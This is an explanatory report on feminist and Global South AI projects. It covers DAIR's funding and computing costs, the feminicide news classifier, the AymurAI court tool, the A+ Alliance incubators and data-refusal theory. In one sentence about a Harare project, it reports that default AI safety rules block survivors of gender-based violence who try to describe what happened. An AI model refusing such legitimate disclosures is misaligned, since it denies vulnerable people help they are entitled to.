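The workers did not get what they asked for in the first recommendation. The article on safety covers accidents, diseases and "any other injuries" to health, but does not name mental health. A national legislature could interpret those words to include psychological harm or to exclude it. It would be hard to credit the report with the convention itself, which took years to negotiate and passed by too large a margin for any single submission to explain.

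The convention also may not cover the companies in all three inquiries. It applies to companies that organise work through digital technology and automated decision-making, which describes the platforms Fuentes Anaya works for. It is much less clear whether this describes an outsourcing company with an office and a payroll, like Sama or Telus. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

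### The price of a computer cluster

Research on AI also needs computers, and most researchers rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. DAIR is building its own cluster. Gebru said in an AI Now Institute interview published in February 2026 that a one-time investment of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year.

A $400,000 cluster would pay for itself in about two and a half months if it replaced cloud computing that costs about $2 million a year. Over four years the cloud would cost nearly $8 million, about 20 times as much as the cluster.

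Gebru gave no breakdown, so the comparison may leave out running costs. A cluster needs electricity, cooling, a room, spare parts and at least one person who can repair it, and its chips are out of date after several years. If, for illustration, running it costs $300,000 a year and it lasts four years, the total is $400,000 a year, including $100,000 for the hardware. That is still a fifth of the cloud bill, and the payback time rises only to about three months.

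How much the machines are used matters more. Cloud customers can stop paying when they stop computing, whereas a cluster DAIR owned would cost almost as much idle as busy. On the same assumptions, owning is cheaper only if DAIR would otherwise rent equivalent machines for more than 20% of the year, or about ten weeks. A small institute that trains a model now and then might not need them that long. Discounts for long cloud contracts would raise the threshold. Gebru's conclusion is probably right for a group with steady work, and the case for owning is stronger if several groups share the machines, as she proposes.

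### A federation of small language groups

Gebru's proposal came from conversations with small companies that build translation and speech tools for African languages. When Meta announced a model that translated 200 languages, 55 of them African, some investors told these companies to close. Customers who wanted several languages did not want to deal with several suppliers, and told the companies to come back when they covered more.

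She proposes a federation in which each group keeps its independence and goes on collecting data and building models for the languages it knows. Members share data and computing power, and customers can buy services for Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages together through a single interface. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* lists Khaya AI, Lesan AI, Algorine, Ghana NLP and Lelapa as participants beside DAIR, and describes plans to run the service on a small custom-built data centre.

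The languages so far include Twi, Ewe and Dagbani from Ghana, Amharic from Ethiopia and isiZulu from South Africa, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Members have to source their data ethically. Lesan, for example, pays speakers of different Tigrinya dialects for their expertise and has collected colloquial speech that is not online.

The foundation also reports that Lesan's system has outperformed Google's and Microsoft's translators in Amharic and Tigrinya. It gives no scores or date, and it funds DAIR, so its report is weak evidence of who is ahead now. Large general models improve quickly, and a small company's lead in one language could disappear with the next release. Control is a better argument for the federation, because a Tigrinya speaker who finds a mistake in Lesan's output can reach someone who understands the sentence and has a reason to fix it.

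A member that shares careful recordings it has spent years paying for has to trust the others not to pass them on, and the group needs a way to divide the income from a joint sale. The federation was still settling its membership requirements when the foundation described it.

### Where the money comes from

DAIR began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. MacArthur has given $2.25 million since 2023. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists an $800,000 grant in 2025 for one year and ten months, and the Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists $1.25 million from January 2025 to September 2026. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $1.15 million a year. The cloud bill in Gebru's comparison would have used up all of that, so her interest in a cluster is understandable.

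Both are grants for general support, so the foundations do not pick the projects, but they can still decline to renew. When she launched DAIR, Gebru wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. Miceli had a milder version of this problem with potential funders of the Inquiry, who nodded politely until they understood that workers would name the companies exploiting them. The German research ministry eventually paid for part of it, alongside DAIR.

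DAIR planned from the start to earn money by consulting on AI ethics. According to its website, it is still working out whether it can provide any services. Gebru told Scientific American in June 2026 that the first thing American science needs is funding that does not come from corporations or the military. Foundations only partly meet that condition, because their endowments often came from corporate fortunes.

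### What an outside institute cannot see

The data workers gave DAIR an inside view that no company would have granted. They had read the instructions, watched the videos and seen how managers treated complaints. But they worked for contractors, several steps away from the laboratories that train the leading models. An institute like DAIR cannot inspect those models' training data or test a system before its release unless the developer agrees, and the developer can set conditions.

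*Gender Shades* needed no permission from the companies, because anyone could send a photograph to the three products and each returned one of two answers. Such a test is much harder to run on a chatbot that accepts any request, but outsiders can still record failures after release. Gebru's example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which transcribed a remark about a necklace as one about a terrorist's knife and a killing.

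In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), a Democracy Now! interview about her 2026 Right Livelihood Award, Gebru said that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent to escape liability under existing laws. Whisper's fabricated transcriptions support the "faulty, unreliable" part of her description. They are weak evidence about how capable the most advanced models are, because a system can fail at a simple transcription and still do expert work on other tasks. Testers need access to a new model, preferably before its public release, to find out whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. DAIR lacks that access and, because of the questions it has chosen to study, has no programme for such testing.

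## Applying data feminism to an AI project

DAIR's booklet contains questions about how researchers should treat the people they work with. The principles of data feminism are broader, and a team can use them to decide whether to start an AI project, what to build and who should have a say. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restated the seven principles from their book and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. Each principle is written as a commitment, which a project team can turn into a question.

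| Principle | Question for the project team |
|---|---|
| Examine power | Who designs, owns and profits from the system, and who bears the costs? |
| Challenge power | Would it give more power to people who have little, and should anyone build it at all? |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Which categories, such as two genders, would it impose on people? |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Does the team accept what people have lived through as evidence? |
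| Embrace pluralism | Do the people most affected help to decide what to build? |
| Consider context | Who produced the data, under what conditions, and what is missing? |
| Make labour visible | Who did the work, including the labelling, and did they get credit and pay? |
| Environmental impact (proposed) | Who suffers from the energy and water use, and who benefits? |
| Consent (proposed) | Did the people in the data agree, and can they change their minds? |

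Klein and D'Ignazio's discussion of tenant screening shows how the first two questions can change a project. Landlords use software that draws on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. An audit in the style of *Gender Shades* would test whether the software makes more mistakes about Black applicants. But even if the score were more accurate, landlords would know far more about tenants than tenants know about them. Klein and D'Ignazio would prefer tools that serve tenants, and they mention that tenants cannot look up a landlord's history of unfair evictions.

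The consent principle is the least developed. Klein and D'Ignazio start from Planned Parenthood's model of sexual consent, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Training a language model on other people's web pages without their knowledge fails most of these conditions. They accept the criticism that this model is too individual and want some form of collective consent, but they don't explain how a group would give or withdraw it.

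### The paradox of exposure

Challenging power often means collecting data that governments and companies have neglected. D'Ignazio and Klein warned of a danger they named the paradox of exposure, in which those who would gain most from being counted can also be those most endangered by it. Abortion in the United States is a plausible example. A clinic network needs to know how many people seek abortions and where they live, but Klein and D'Ignazio point out that personal data has become a legal weapon against people who seek them.

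They offer no formula for weighing the gain against the danger. Citing the Feminist Data Manifest-No, a 2019 declaration of refusals, they say a team should ask before starting whether a technical project is appropriate at all, and whether it has considered the possible harms together with the community.

### What the activists wanted from a classifier

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Many governments in the Americas have made it a crime but publish little reliable data about it, so activists keep their own records, known as counterdata. They search the news and copy the details of each killing into a spreadsheet.

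Data Against Feminicide, a project that D'Ignazio founded with three colleagues, set out to make recording feminicides easier for activists. One of the colleagues, Helena Suárez Val, had been recording killings in Uruguay for years. The team began by interviewing ten activist groups in six countries. *Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) describes the activists' data work as centred on care, memory and justice. The groups had little time or money, struggled to get official data and found reading about murders a mental strain. They were also frustrated at having to read many reports of the same killing.

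*Feminicide & machine learning* (2020), the project's first paper, proposed automating only part of the work by ranking articles according to how likely they were to describe a feminicide. Software that filled in the spreadsheet would have saved the most time, but the activists who designed the tool with D'Ignazio resisted full automation. They thought no single definition of feminicide could fit every case, and they saw recording the cases themselves as "memory justice", a way to honour each woman so that people would not forget her.

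The team therefore built two limited tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places and dates in an article. The other searches the news every day, scores each article, groups reports that seem to describe the same event and emails the likely ones to the activists, who read them and decide what to record.

### How the team labelled the news and how well the tool worked

One activist group supplied a sample search query. The researchers and that group marked which of the resulting articles described a feminicide, and other groups sent further examples. The English and Spanish models each learned from about 400 labelled articles. The people who would use the tool therefore helped choose and label the examples.

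*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that the pilot used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that estimates the probability that an article describes a feminicide from its text. On 74 articles that the model had not seen, it was right 81% of the time and caught 93% of the real cases. It therefore made about 14 errors, at most five of which were missed cases, so most were false alarms. This is a sensible balance for the activists, because a missed article may leave a woman uncounted, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. But the test was small, and feminicides made up a much larger share of its articles than of the daily news.

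*News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, reports figures from actual use. Women Count USA, which records killings across the United States, used a broad query that matched roughly 15,000 stories a day. The model forwarded 0.94% of them, or about 140. For Mumalá, a group in Argentina with a narrower query, it forwarded 9% of about 800, or roughly 70. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources new to the project. Bhargava and colleagues call the results highly relevant but don't report what share of the emailed stories were real cases.

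The tool worked much worse for groups that recorded the killings of Black and Indigenous women. Seven groups tested it for eight weeks in spring 2021, and each week they rated from 1 to 5 whether it had made their work easier. The group recording missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls gave it an average of 2.55. Groups recording Black women's deaths involving police officers and feminicides of Black women gave it 2.75 and 2.83. The other four groups averaged 3.86. In some weeks the three groups received no relevant articles, and at other times they received too many irrelevant ones.

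Dogan suggests that the training examples may have included too few articles about Black and Indigenous victims. News coverage also contributed to the problem, since reporters often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans victims. Some Black and Indigenous outlets publish only on Facebook, by text message or as PDF files, which the system could not read.

The researchers responded by training new models with the affected groups. To find police killings of women, for example, one model identifies articles about police violence, and a second, trained only on such articles, identifies which of them report feminicides. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting more labelled articles to target the models' weaknesses and debating with activists whom the word "feminicide" should include. Bhargava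 and colleagues found, as one would expect, that the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles, though this was an early evaluation and they give no figure. No model can find a killing that nobody reported, and Dogan concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent such failures.

By the time of Bhargava and colleagues' paper, 26 groups had set up projects, and the system was processing around 100,000 stories a day. Activists had helped decide what the system did, but it ran on the researchers' servers, and the activists had no control over whether it kept running. When Media Cloud, a news archive that supplied many of the articles, failed in late 2021, the system delivered nothing for more than three months and many people stopped using it.

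### When participation comes too late

Klein and D'Ignazio contrast the classifier with the many AI tools that developers build without consulting anyone and that nobody ends up using. They also accept a warning from Mona Sloane and colleagues that "participation is not a design fix for machine learning". A team can invite people for show, take their knowledge without paying properly for it, or consult them only after making the important decisions.

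D'Ignazio later helped to test how common this is. For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from charities, international organisations and government services who had worked with technical teams on 14 "AI for social good" projects. Many had expected a working product, but only two projects had been deployed, though some of the others were still running. The interviewees still believed in the projects' potential, but said that the priorities of funders and technical teams often displaced their own. They wanted to join at the idea stage and to lead projects jointly, which would also let a community organisation stop a project it did not need. Lin and colleagues add that community organisations should be paid fairly for their expertise.

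### The annotation workshops

The feminicide project's next idea was a tool to recognise harmful reporting, such as articles that blame the victim. The tool needed labelled examples, which companies usually buy from low-paid workers who have no say in the categories. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026, *Reimagining Data Work*) instead asked activists, journalists and researchers to label the examples and help write the categories. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part.

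The first workshop, held online in three languages, brought together 50 people. They read news articles in small groups, labelled them with a draft list of good and bad practices, and discussed their choices. The researchers responded to their comments by adding images to the task and a category for grammar that hides the killer's responsibility. A Spanish workshop with 31 people and an English one with 14 followed. Afterwards 28 people continued labelling alone, with a group chat and weekly meetings for support. They labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have outsourced a task like this and finished it in a week.

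The principles of pluralism and context soon came into conflict. Pluralism was a reason to hold one discussion among people from many countries, but a single list of categories lost the context that made the labels meaningful. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and some Spanish speakers read it as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. People also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing.

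Deciding whether to name the victim is even harder. Some news organisations do so to honour her, but Korean media usually withhold the name to protect the family's privacy. Among the Apache and some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead is taboo. The paradox of exposure extends to the victim's relatives, because publishing her name makes the killing harder to ignore but can also hurt them.

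Klein and D'Ignazio's wording of the pluralism principle gives priority to local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge, which helps when a community disagrees with an engineer but doesn't settle a disagreement between two affected communities. Gao and colleagues' answer is "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough for one purpose in one context. They stopped looking for a universal list and split the workshops by language. The Spanish workshops went fairly well because most participants came from Latin America and could form groups by country or region. One group, for example, changed the category for stereotyping outsiders after discussing how the mention of machete blows stigmatises people in the Caribbean. The English workshops were much harder because participants came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya.

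Splitting the workshops doubled the organisers' work, and they were still discussing whether they could run one in Portuguese. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. Tactical consensus is a reasonable way to finish a data set, but it would be much harder to use between tenants and landlords, for example.

Pay raised similar problems. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered and the researchers' universities could not easily pay so many. Participants in the later workshops received $60, or $100 if they led a discussion. Those who continued labelling received $40 plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five articles, so the person who labelled 60 earned at most $190, just over $3 an article. The researchers considered asking participants how to set the rates, but thought this would burden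 them with a decision they could hardly influence. That is a poor reason to leave them out, since researchers and participants are most likely to have opposing interests over pay.

The researchers had hoped that AI could help, but participants feared it would make stories more alike, remove the humanity from the writing and produce false information. One participant hoped the discussions themselves would teach people to read the news critically, so that the tool "may ultimately be unnecessary". Gao and colleagues came to treat building AI mainly as an occasion for such discussions. Survey respondents rated what they had learned at 4.6 out of 5 on average. This is weak evidence for the method, because they had all joined partly to learn about feminist AI, and the study did not compare their labels with those of ordinary contractors or test whether any newsroom changed its coverage.

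### Large models

Activists could influence the feminicide classifier early because it was small. A large language model needs vast amounts of text and computing power before anyone can try it, so its developers have made the main choices by the time a community group sees it. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that this makes early participation far harder. They welcome open models such as BLOOM and OLMo, but think the technical demands of training still exclude small groups.

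Klein and D'Ignazio see a way forward in work that Maria Antoniak led on a possible chatbot for pregnancy. Before building anything, her team surveyed pregnant people and health workers about their hopes and fears, and drew up a set of values to guide later projects. Klein and D'Ignazio also suggest public, tax-funded AI systems that citizens would help design. Neither proposal gives people a say in the models that companies have already trained. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) offers people a more limited role through a method for checking whether a language model's answers match the values of those who work on transformative and restorative justice.

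Today's general-purpose models could probably use a written definition of feminicide to sort news articles, without 400 labelled examples. Activists could then change what the tool looks for by editing the definition. But they would depend on the company that runs the model, unless they could run an open one themselves.

Klein and D'Ignazio discuss hypothetical harm briefly, under the principle about emotion and embodiment. Their examples are AI that develops nuclear weapons and questions of moral "alignment", which none of the nine principles addresses directly. They argue that researchers who study present harm are listened to less, and one of their examples is LAION, a collection of images and text for training AI. Teams led by Black women found misogynistic, racist and pornographic material in it, but LAION's makers took notice only after white researchers at Stanford repeated the work.

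## Building feminist AI in the Global South

Activists who used the feminicide classifier relied on servers that researchers ran for them. Several networks want people in Africa, Asia and Latin America to build and keep their own tools instead, and call these tools feminist AI. The A+ Alliance, a coalition of technologists, activists and academics, defines the term in *Incubating Feminist AI* (2025) as AI that delivers equality and is designed "with inclusion at the core". It also acknowledges there that "no one knows what Feminist AI is", which is one reason it runs workshops on feminist ideas for new grantees.

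### The networks and their tasks

The A+ Alliance finds, trains and pays teams to build feminist AI. Women at the Table, a Geneva organisation, and Ciudadanía Inteligente founded it in 2019. In 2020 it launched the Feminist AI Research Network, or f&lt;a+i&gt;r, with money from a Canadian public funder, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC). From 2021 to 2024 the Costa Rica Institute of Technology managed the funds, and three universities ran regional hubs: Tecnológico de Monterrey for Latin America and the Caribbean, Chulalongkorn University for South-East Asia, and the American University in Cairo for the Middle East and North Africa.

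The similarly named Feminist Internet Research Network funds studies rather than software. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) leads it, also with IDRC funding. One of its teams studied why Latin American governments use automated decisions in public services and what this means for gender equality and reproductive rights. In March 2026, the network published ten reports on gender-based violence committed through technology.

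Pollicy, a Ugandan organisation, began in 2016 with data literacy and moved on to how institutions govern data. Its most unusual project is an Afrofeminist data museum, a travelling multisensory exhibition. Coding Rights, in Brazil, works on the stories people tell about technology. Joana Varon wrote its contribution to Derechos Digitales' *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024* (2024), which is about inventing new narratives on science fiction and AI. IT for Change, in India, focuses on the economic rules behind AI, such as trade, tax and competition law. DataGénero, in Argentina, builds software for courts.

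### From paper to pilot

The Feminist AI Research Network moved projects through three stages of about six months each. A team first wrote a paper proposing a system that a community needed. If the network selected it, the team talked to users, sketched the design on paper and built a prototype. In the pilot stage, the team planned how to put the tool into use and looked for a university or government partner that would keep it going. Teams met network staff every two weeks. The network paid half of each grant at the start and half after checking the finished work.

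In its call for proposals, f&lt;a+i&gt;r (2021) planned to fund nine papers a year for three years and to develop three of each nine into prototypes and one into a pilot, for a total of 27 papers, nine prototypes and three pilots. The Alliance's final list has only 18 projects, but five of them reached a pilot. Of the rest, nine stopped at the paper and four at the prototype. One of the five pilots is a human rights course and toolbox, not an AI system.

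Managing the grants was harder than the three-stage diagram suggests. María Estrada, Aurelio Sanabria and colleagues, who handled the money in Costa Rica, describe the problems in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI*. They had to budget in Costa Rican currency, but they received Canadian dollars and paid most people in US dollars. They redid their accounts several times as IDRC changed its instructions on exchange rates. Each delay in approval held up the next payment to everyone else. Near the end they learned that IDRC would release the last 15% of the budget only after approving the final report, so they had to take out a loan. They recommend a reserve of at least 10%, which would not have covered that gap on its own.

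### AymurAI, a tool for court rulings

AymurAI is the network's best-documented success. DataGénero developed the tool with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires, which had adopted an open data policy in 2016. In *When data makes a difference* (2025), Ivana Feldfeber, who co-founded DataGénero in 2021, told the Swedish university KTH that official records of violence in Latin America often did not give the victim's gender. Court rulings contained the details, but courts could not publish them without exposing the people involved.

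In its *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026), the Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, which administers the city's courts, explains how AymurAI processes a ruling. A court official opens the program, which connects to the judiciary's own server, and chooses one of two functions.

The first function builds a data set. The official uploads the ruling, and the software highlights the passages it predicts are relevant. Clicking a highlighted passage copies it into a form beside the text, and the official can type something else if the software is wrong. When the official confirms the answers, the software adds the case to a database as a new row.

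The second function anonymises the document. The software labels names and other sensitive details. The official then removes wrong labels, adds missing ones and downloads a copy with those details taken out.

The human check is necessary. DataGénero published test results for an early version of the extraction model, trained on 1,200 rulings that eight people had labelled by hand. The model found 95% of names, and 94% of the passages it marked as names were correct. At that rate, a ruling that names people 20 times would still contain one of those names if nobody checked it. The model did much worse when it had to interpret the text. It found 59% of the passages that indicated gender-based violence, and only 49% of the passages it marked as such were correct. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the two kinds of error, it scored 0.95 for names, 0.54 for gender-based violence and 0.73 on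 average over all categories.

The software was good at copying out facts but poor at answering the project's central question, which the official has to settle. Activists made a similar choice with the feminicide classifier by recording cases themselves. The scores are for a prototype, and the current version may do better. They also come from one court's rulings, and DataGénero warned that the model might not work under other legal systems.

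Courts still use AymurAI. A committee on AI standards in the Buenos Aires judiciary approved it in September 2025, and the council updated the manual on 25 August 2026. According to the committee's minutes, *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), Pablo Casas presented the tool and said that judiciaries in the provinces of Chubut, Entre Ríos and Misiones used it, as did users in Chile. KTH also names the prosecutor's office in Costa Rica as a user. These reports don't establish how many rulings users have processed or whether the resulting data have changed a policy.

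DataGénero could end up with many AymurAI users and little data on gender-based violence. Casas presented AymurAI mainly as an anonymiser, and the other officials who showed interest wanted it for that. In the manual's introduction the council mentions efficiency, transparency and open justice, but not gender-based violence. The anonymiser and the database work independently, so a court can anonymise every ruling and never add a row to the database. A tool that saves clerks time will probably spread faster than one that gives them a form about violence to fill in.

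AymurAI is free and open source. Casas also stressed that it keeps rulings away from commercial AI models. Juan Corvalán, who attended the meeting for the city's prosecutors and showed a platform of his own, replied in effect that whether a system can last matters more than whether it is free. There is some support for his point in the manual, under which officials with a problem must email or WhatsApp DataGénero, so a public court system depends on a small charity for repairs.

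### A safety app and a test for stereotypes

SafeHER, an app for women who use public transport in Manila, did not get as far. Hazel Biana and colleagues at De La Salle University began with a paper on women's mobility. The A+ Alliance says 80% of women commuters in the city report harassment or sexual assault. The app combines self-defence functions with ways for women to act together. During the pilot, the team ran simulations with local police, and the university planned to adopt the app for its female students. Simulations are a sensible first step, but they don't test whether a frightened passenger will use the app on a crowded bus or whether the police will come.

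Two computer scientists at the University of Córdoba in Argentina and Vía Libre, a digital rights organisation, developed E.D.I.A., a tool that lets people who understand discrimination but do not program look for stereotypes in language software. At first the team could test only single words. Six months later, newer technology let them test words in context and combine two contrasts, such as female and male with fat and thin. For the pilot, the team set out to train 500 secondary school teachers to use the tool in class and to gather examples of Argentine stereotypes.

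The two Argentine tools give their users different kinds of power. An official who finds a mistake in AymurAI can correct it on the screen, but a teacher who uses E.D.I.A. to find a stereotype in a model has to rely on the model's developer to fix it.

### Two declarations from 2023

In March 2023, IT for Change and DAWN, a network of feminists from the Global South, issued *The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice* (2023). In July, Pollicy brought together 25 activists, lawyers, academics and human rights defenders, and the *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023) followed. Both groups oppose surveillance and the use of personal data for profit, but they disagree about ownership.

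DAWN and IT for Change want data sovereignty. They argue that a people's right to its natural wealth should extend to its data, and that society should govern large pools of data as a commons that neither companies nor individuals own. Pollicy and its partners write, "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" but do not define the term. They may mean control by states or companies, since they call surveillance a historical tool of patriarchy and defend each person's full control over personal data. In the same clause, however, they promise to lobby governments for data centres on the African continent, which would give African states more control over data.

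The Declaration covers labour in more detail than the Manifesto. DAWN and IT for Change want platforms that women lead and workers own, and state-funded social care so that women's unpaid work no longer fills the gap. The Manifesto's labour demand is that donors recognise activists' work as real work. Pollicy has since turned to technology and data workers in a separate manifesto, "Fair Digital Kazi".

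Both groups want public infrastructure. Besides data centres, the Declaration calls for community networks to replace central servers, democratic control of the systems behind welfare and public services, and international taxes to fund these measures. It reads like a programme for governments, while the Manifesto is closer to a set of promises a movement makes to itself, including one to treat joy as a form of resistance.

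Neither text mentions human extinction or the loss of control over AI. The Declaration mentions "sentient algorithms" only as one of the things people now live with online, in a passage about protection from sexism, racism and hate. Its omission of these risks is unsurprising because it came out in the same month as the pause letter. The Manifesto came out weeks after the extinction statement, so its drafters had probably heard of the warning and had other things to discuss. Their omission is weak evidence that they thought the danger unreal.

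### At the India AI Impact Summit

The India AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026, was the first in its series held in the Global South. On 18 February, IT for Change and its partners held a roundtable nearby for more than 40 people from civil society, research and policy. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) summarise the results in *AI Governance from the South*. They object that the emphasis on AI safety confines governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and neglects existing inequality.

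The participants proposed "baselines", conditions that every AI system must meet from mining to use, and "redlines" that apply when somebody breaks those conditions. Lead companies would share legal liability for how their subcontractors treat workers. Meta, for example, would share liability for workers at an outsourcing firm like Sama, which the ILO's new convention may not cover. Regulators would refuse AI systems whose makers cannot show the labour conditions along the supply chain.

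Some of the redlines concern dangers that worry existential-risk researchers. The participants would ban AI in autonomous weapons and in any use of force without meaningful human accountability. They would also not permit AI systems and infrastructure that exceed set ecological limits. Depending on where regulators put the limit, this could stop the largest training runs, as the pause letter proposed, though for quite different reasons. Like the letter's drafters, Shobhit S. and Sanjay give no number for the limit.

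IT for Change also used the summit to promote *ReGenAI*, a "New Deal" for the AI economy that grew out of a conference it held in autumn 2025. CIPESA, a digital policy organisation for East and Southern Africa, endorsed it there. None of this seems to have changed the official outcome. A participant from the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales reported in its column *AI Impact Summit* (2026) that 89 countries adopted a declaration of voluntary commitments, that civil society had little space, and that the exhibition showed military and surveillance systems beside educational products. But the column welcomed the declaration's references to continuing United Nations talks. In July, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance turned to those talks with a joint statement.

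### What the networks run now

The A+ Alliance, now led by Women at the Table and Code for Africa, began the Gender & AI Innovation Collective in the month of the summit and is running it in Africa until June 2027. Seven teams from six countries are spending six months building prototypes, which they own.

A team in Addis Ababa is making an assistant that tells women factory workers, in spoken Amharic, how much overtime pay they are owed, without leaving a record on the phone. A team in Harare is building a first point of contact in Shona for survivors of gender-based violence, and is writing its own safety rules because the default ones in AI models block survivors who try to describe what happened. A Lagos organisation is adapting an open medical language model to Pidgin English so that birth attendants can screen for emergencies offline. The Lagos tool needs the strictest testing of the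 three, since a birth attendant with no clinic nearby has no easy way to check its answers.

Each of these teams needs good speech or text software for a language that large companies serve badly, and few could afford to build it alone. The same problem led DAIR to propose a federation of small language groups.

In April 2026 IT for Change opened its own incubator, the FemFirst Lab, for South and South-East Asia. Its *Call for Applications* offers between 10,000 and 35,000 Canadian dollars over 12 months. Applicants must produce something that works by the end, whereas the older network also funded papers. They must use open-source technology, work with the community concerned, and already have computing power or a plan to get it.

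### Who pays

IDRC has funded the Feminist AI Research Network, the Feminist Internet Research Network, the African collective and the FemFirst Lab. The British foreign ministry also supports the African collective. IDRC says its wider AI partnership with the ministry is worth nearly 70 million Canadian dollars. The largest FemFirst grant is 35,000, less than a tenth of what DAIR's computer cluster would cost.

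Donor funding has evidently not made grantees agree with their donors. IT for Change condemns a "neocolonial" digital order while IDRC funds its incubator. Donors exercise power by deciding which regions may apply and when the work must be finished, so a project that needs five years must win their approval several times. A 12-month grant meets none of the criteria that Pollicy and its partners set in 2023, when they asked for funding that is "abundant, flexible and sustainable".

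So far, pilots seem to continue after their first grant ends when a second funder or a public institution takes them on. The McGovern Foundation paid for AymurAI to expand, and then the courts adopted it. E.D.I.A. won an award from Mozilla. SafeHER's future depended on its university. By contrast, an earlier AI tool at the same Buenos Aires court, from 2019, has an entry in fAIr LAC, an Inter-American Development Bank initiative, that lists a lack of funding among its difficulties. In its *Call for Applications* (2025), the A+ Alliance promised that the African collective would continue "beyond this project". Whether it does will depend on who funds it after June 2027.

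### One South or several

The phrase "Global South" helps these groups find one another and bargain together, but it also hides disagreements. One declaration demands data sovereignty, while the other opposes it. A guide in Derechos Digitales' archive, written in Latin America, accepts that there is no single feminist project even within that region.

Practical differences matter as much. Africa was not one of the three f&lt;a+i&gt;r hubs and had a separate sister network. National laws or policies kept some researchers in the Middle East and North Africa from taking part. The network publicised its work only in English, which Estrada and colleagues say limited its local reach. Governments in the South also do not necessarily share southern feminists' goals. India's leaders presented their summit as a chance for the Global South to be heard, and used it to secure investment from the American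 companies whose power the nearby roundtable was trying to limit.

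## Refusing data collection and AI systems

The redlines from IT for Change's roundtable in New Delhi depend on regulators for enforcement. People with no regulator on their side can still refuse data collection and AI systems, and feminist and Indigenous scholars have developed a theory of how and why they do so.

### Where the idea comes from

Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist from Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, interviewed people there about who belongs to the community. Canadian law had long imposed its own answer, so what people said could be used against them. Some did not tell Simpson everything they knew. In "On Ethnographic Refusal" (2007), she treated these silences as political acts and held back material herself. In a passage that Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues (2023) quote in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, she wrote that some liberal thinkers see such limits as "a violation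 of shared standards of justice and truth". They have a point when leaders use secrecy against their own members, but Simpson's argument is much stronger when readers belong to a society that can use the answers against the people who gave them.

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang extended the argument to research in general in "R-Words: Refusing Research" (2014). Their three axioms are that scholars invite oppressed people to speak only about their pain, that universities do not deserve some forms of knowledge, and that research may not be what a community needs. The third is the easiest to act on, because a team can ask before starting a study whether a lawyer or a clinic would help the community more.

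In "Informed Refusal" (2016), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin examined refusal in medicine and border control. Researchers have procedures for obtaining informed consent, and Benjamin asked for equal attention to refusal. Her main case was a UK Border Agency project that used genetic ancestry tests to screen asylum applicants. According to Zong's *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (2024), the agency encouraged caseworkers to regard anyone who withheld a sample with suspicion. Scientists and refugee advocates criticised the tests publicly, but Benjamin did not want to rely on such "second-hand refusals". She wanted institutions to give the applicants themselves a safe way to object.

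### Opting out, boycotts and pauses

Jonathan Zong, a computer scientist, defines refusal as "saying no without being given permission to say no". Zong (2025) explained in *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31* that a company that offers an opt-out button has already decided what people may object to. Someone who refuses can also ask why the company is collecting the data at all.

People who boycott a company usually want it to change something and will come back when it does, but a refusal need not depend on what the company does. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) discusses the work of the anthropologist Carole McGranahan, who draws a similar distinction between refusal and resistance. For her, someone who resists pushes back against a superior, while someone who refuses claims to be an equal who can decline the relationship. Te Hiku Media refused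 in this sense when it rejected a licensing offer. In practice the categories overlap, and *Data Leverage* (2020) treats refusal as one way for the public to put pressure on technology companies.

A pause has an end date or a condition for resuming. The 2023 letter on AI experiments called for a six-month pause. Oklahoma City's council voted unanimously in 2026 to stop accepting new data centre applications until 31 December, and Native News Online reported that officials would use the time to consider separating small local facilities from very large ones. The word "moratorium" can mean either a pause or a refusal, depending on its terms.

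### The Manifest-No

In August 2019, ten scholars met at the University of Michigan and began drafting the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, a declaration that Klein and D'Ignazio later cited. Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) published a short version with ten points and a full version with 32. Nearly every point pairs a sentence beginning "We refuse" with one beginning "We commit".

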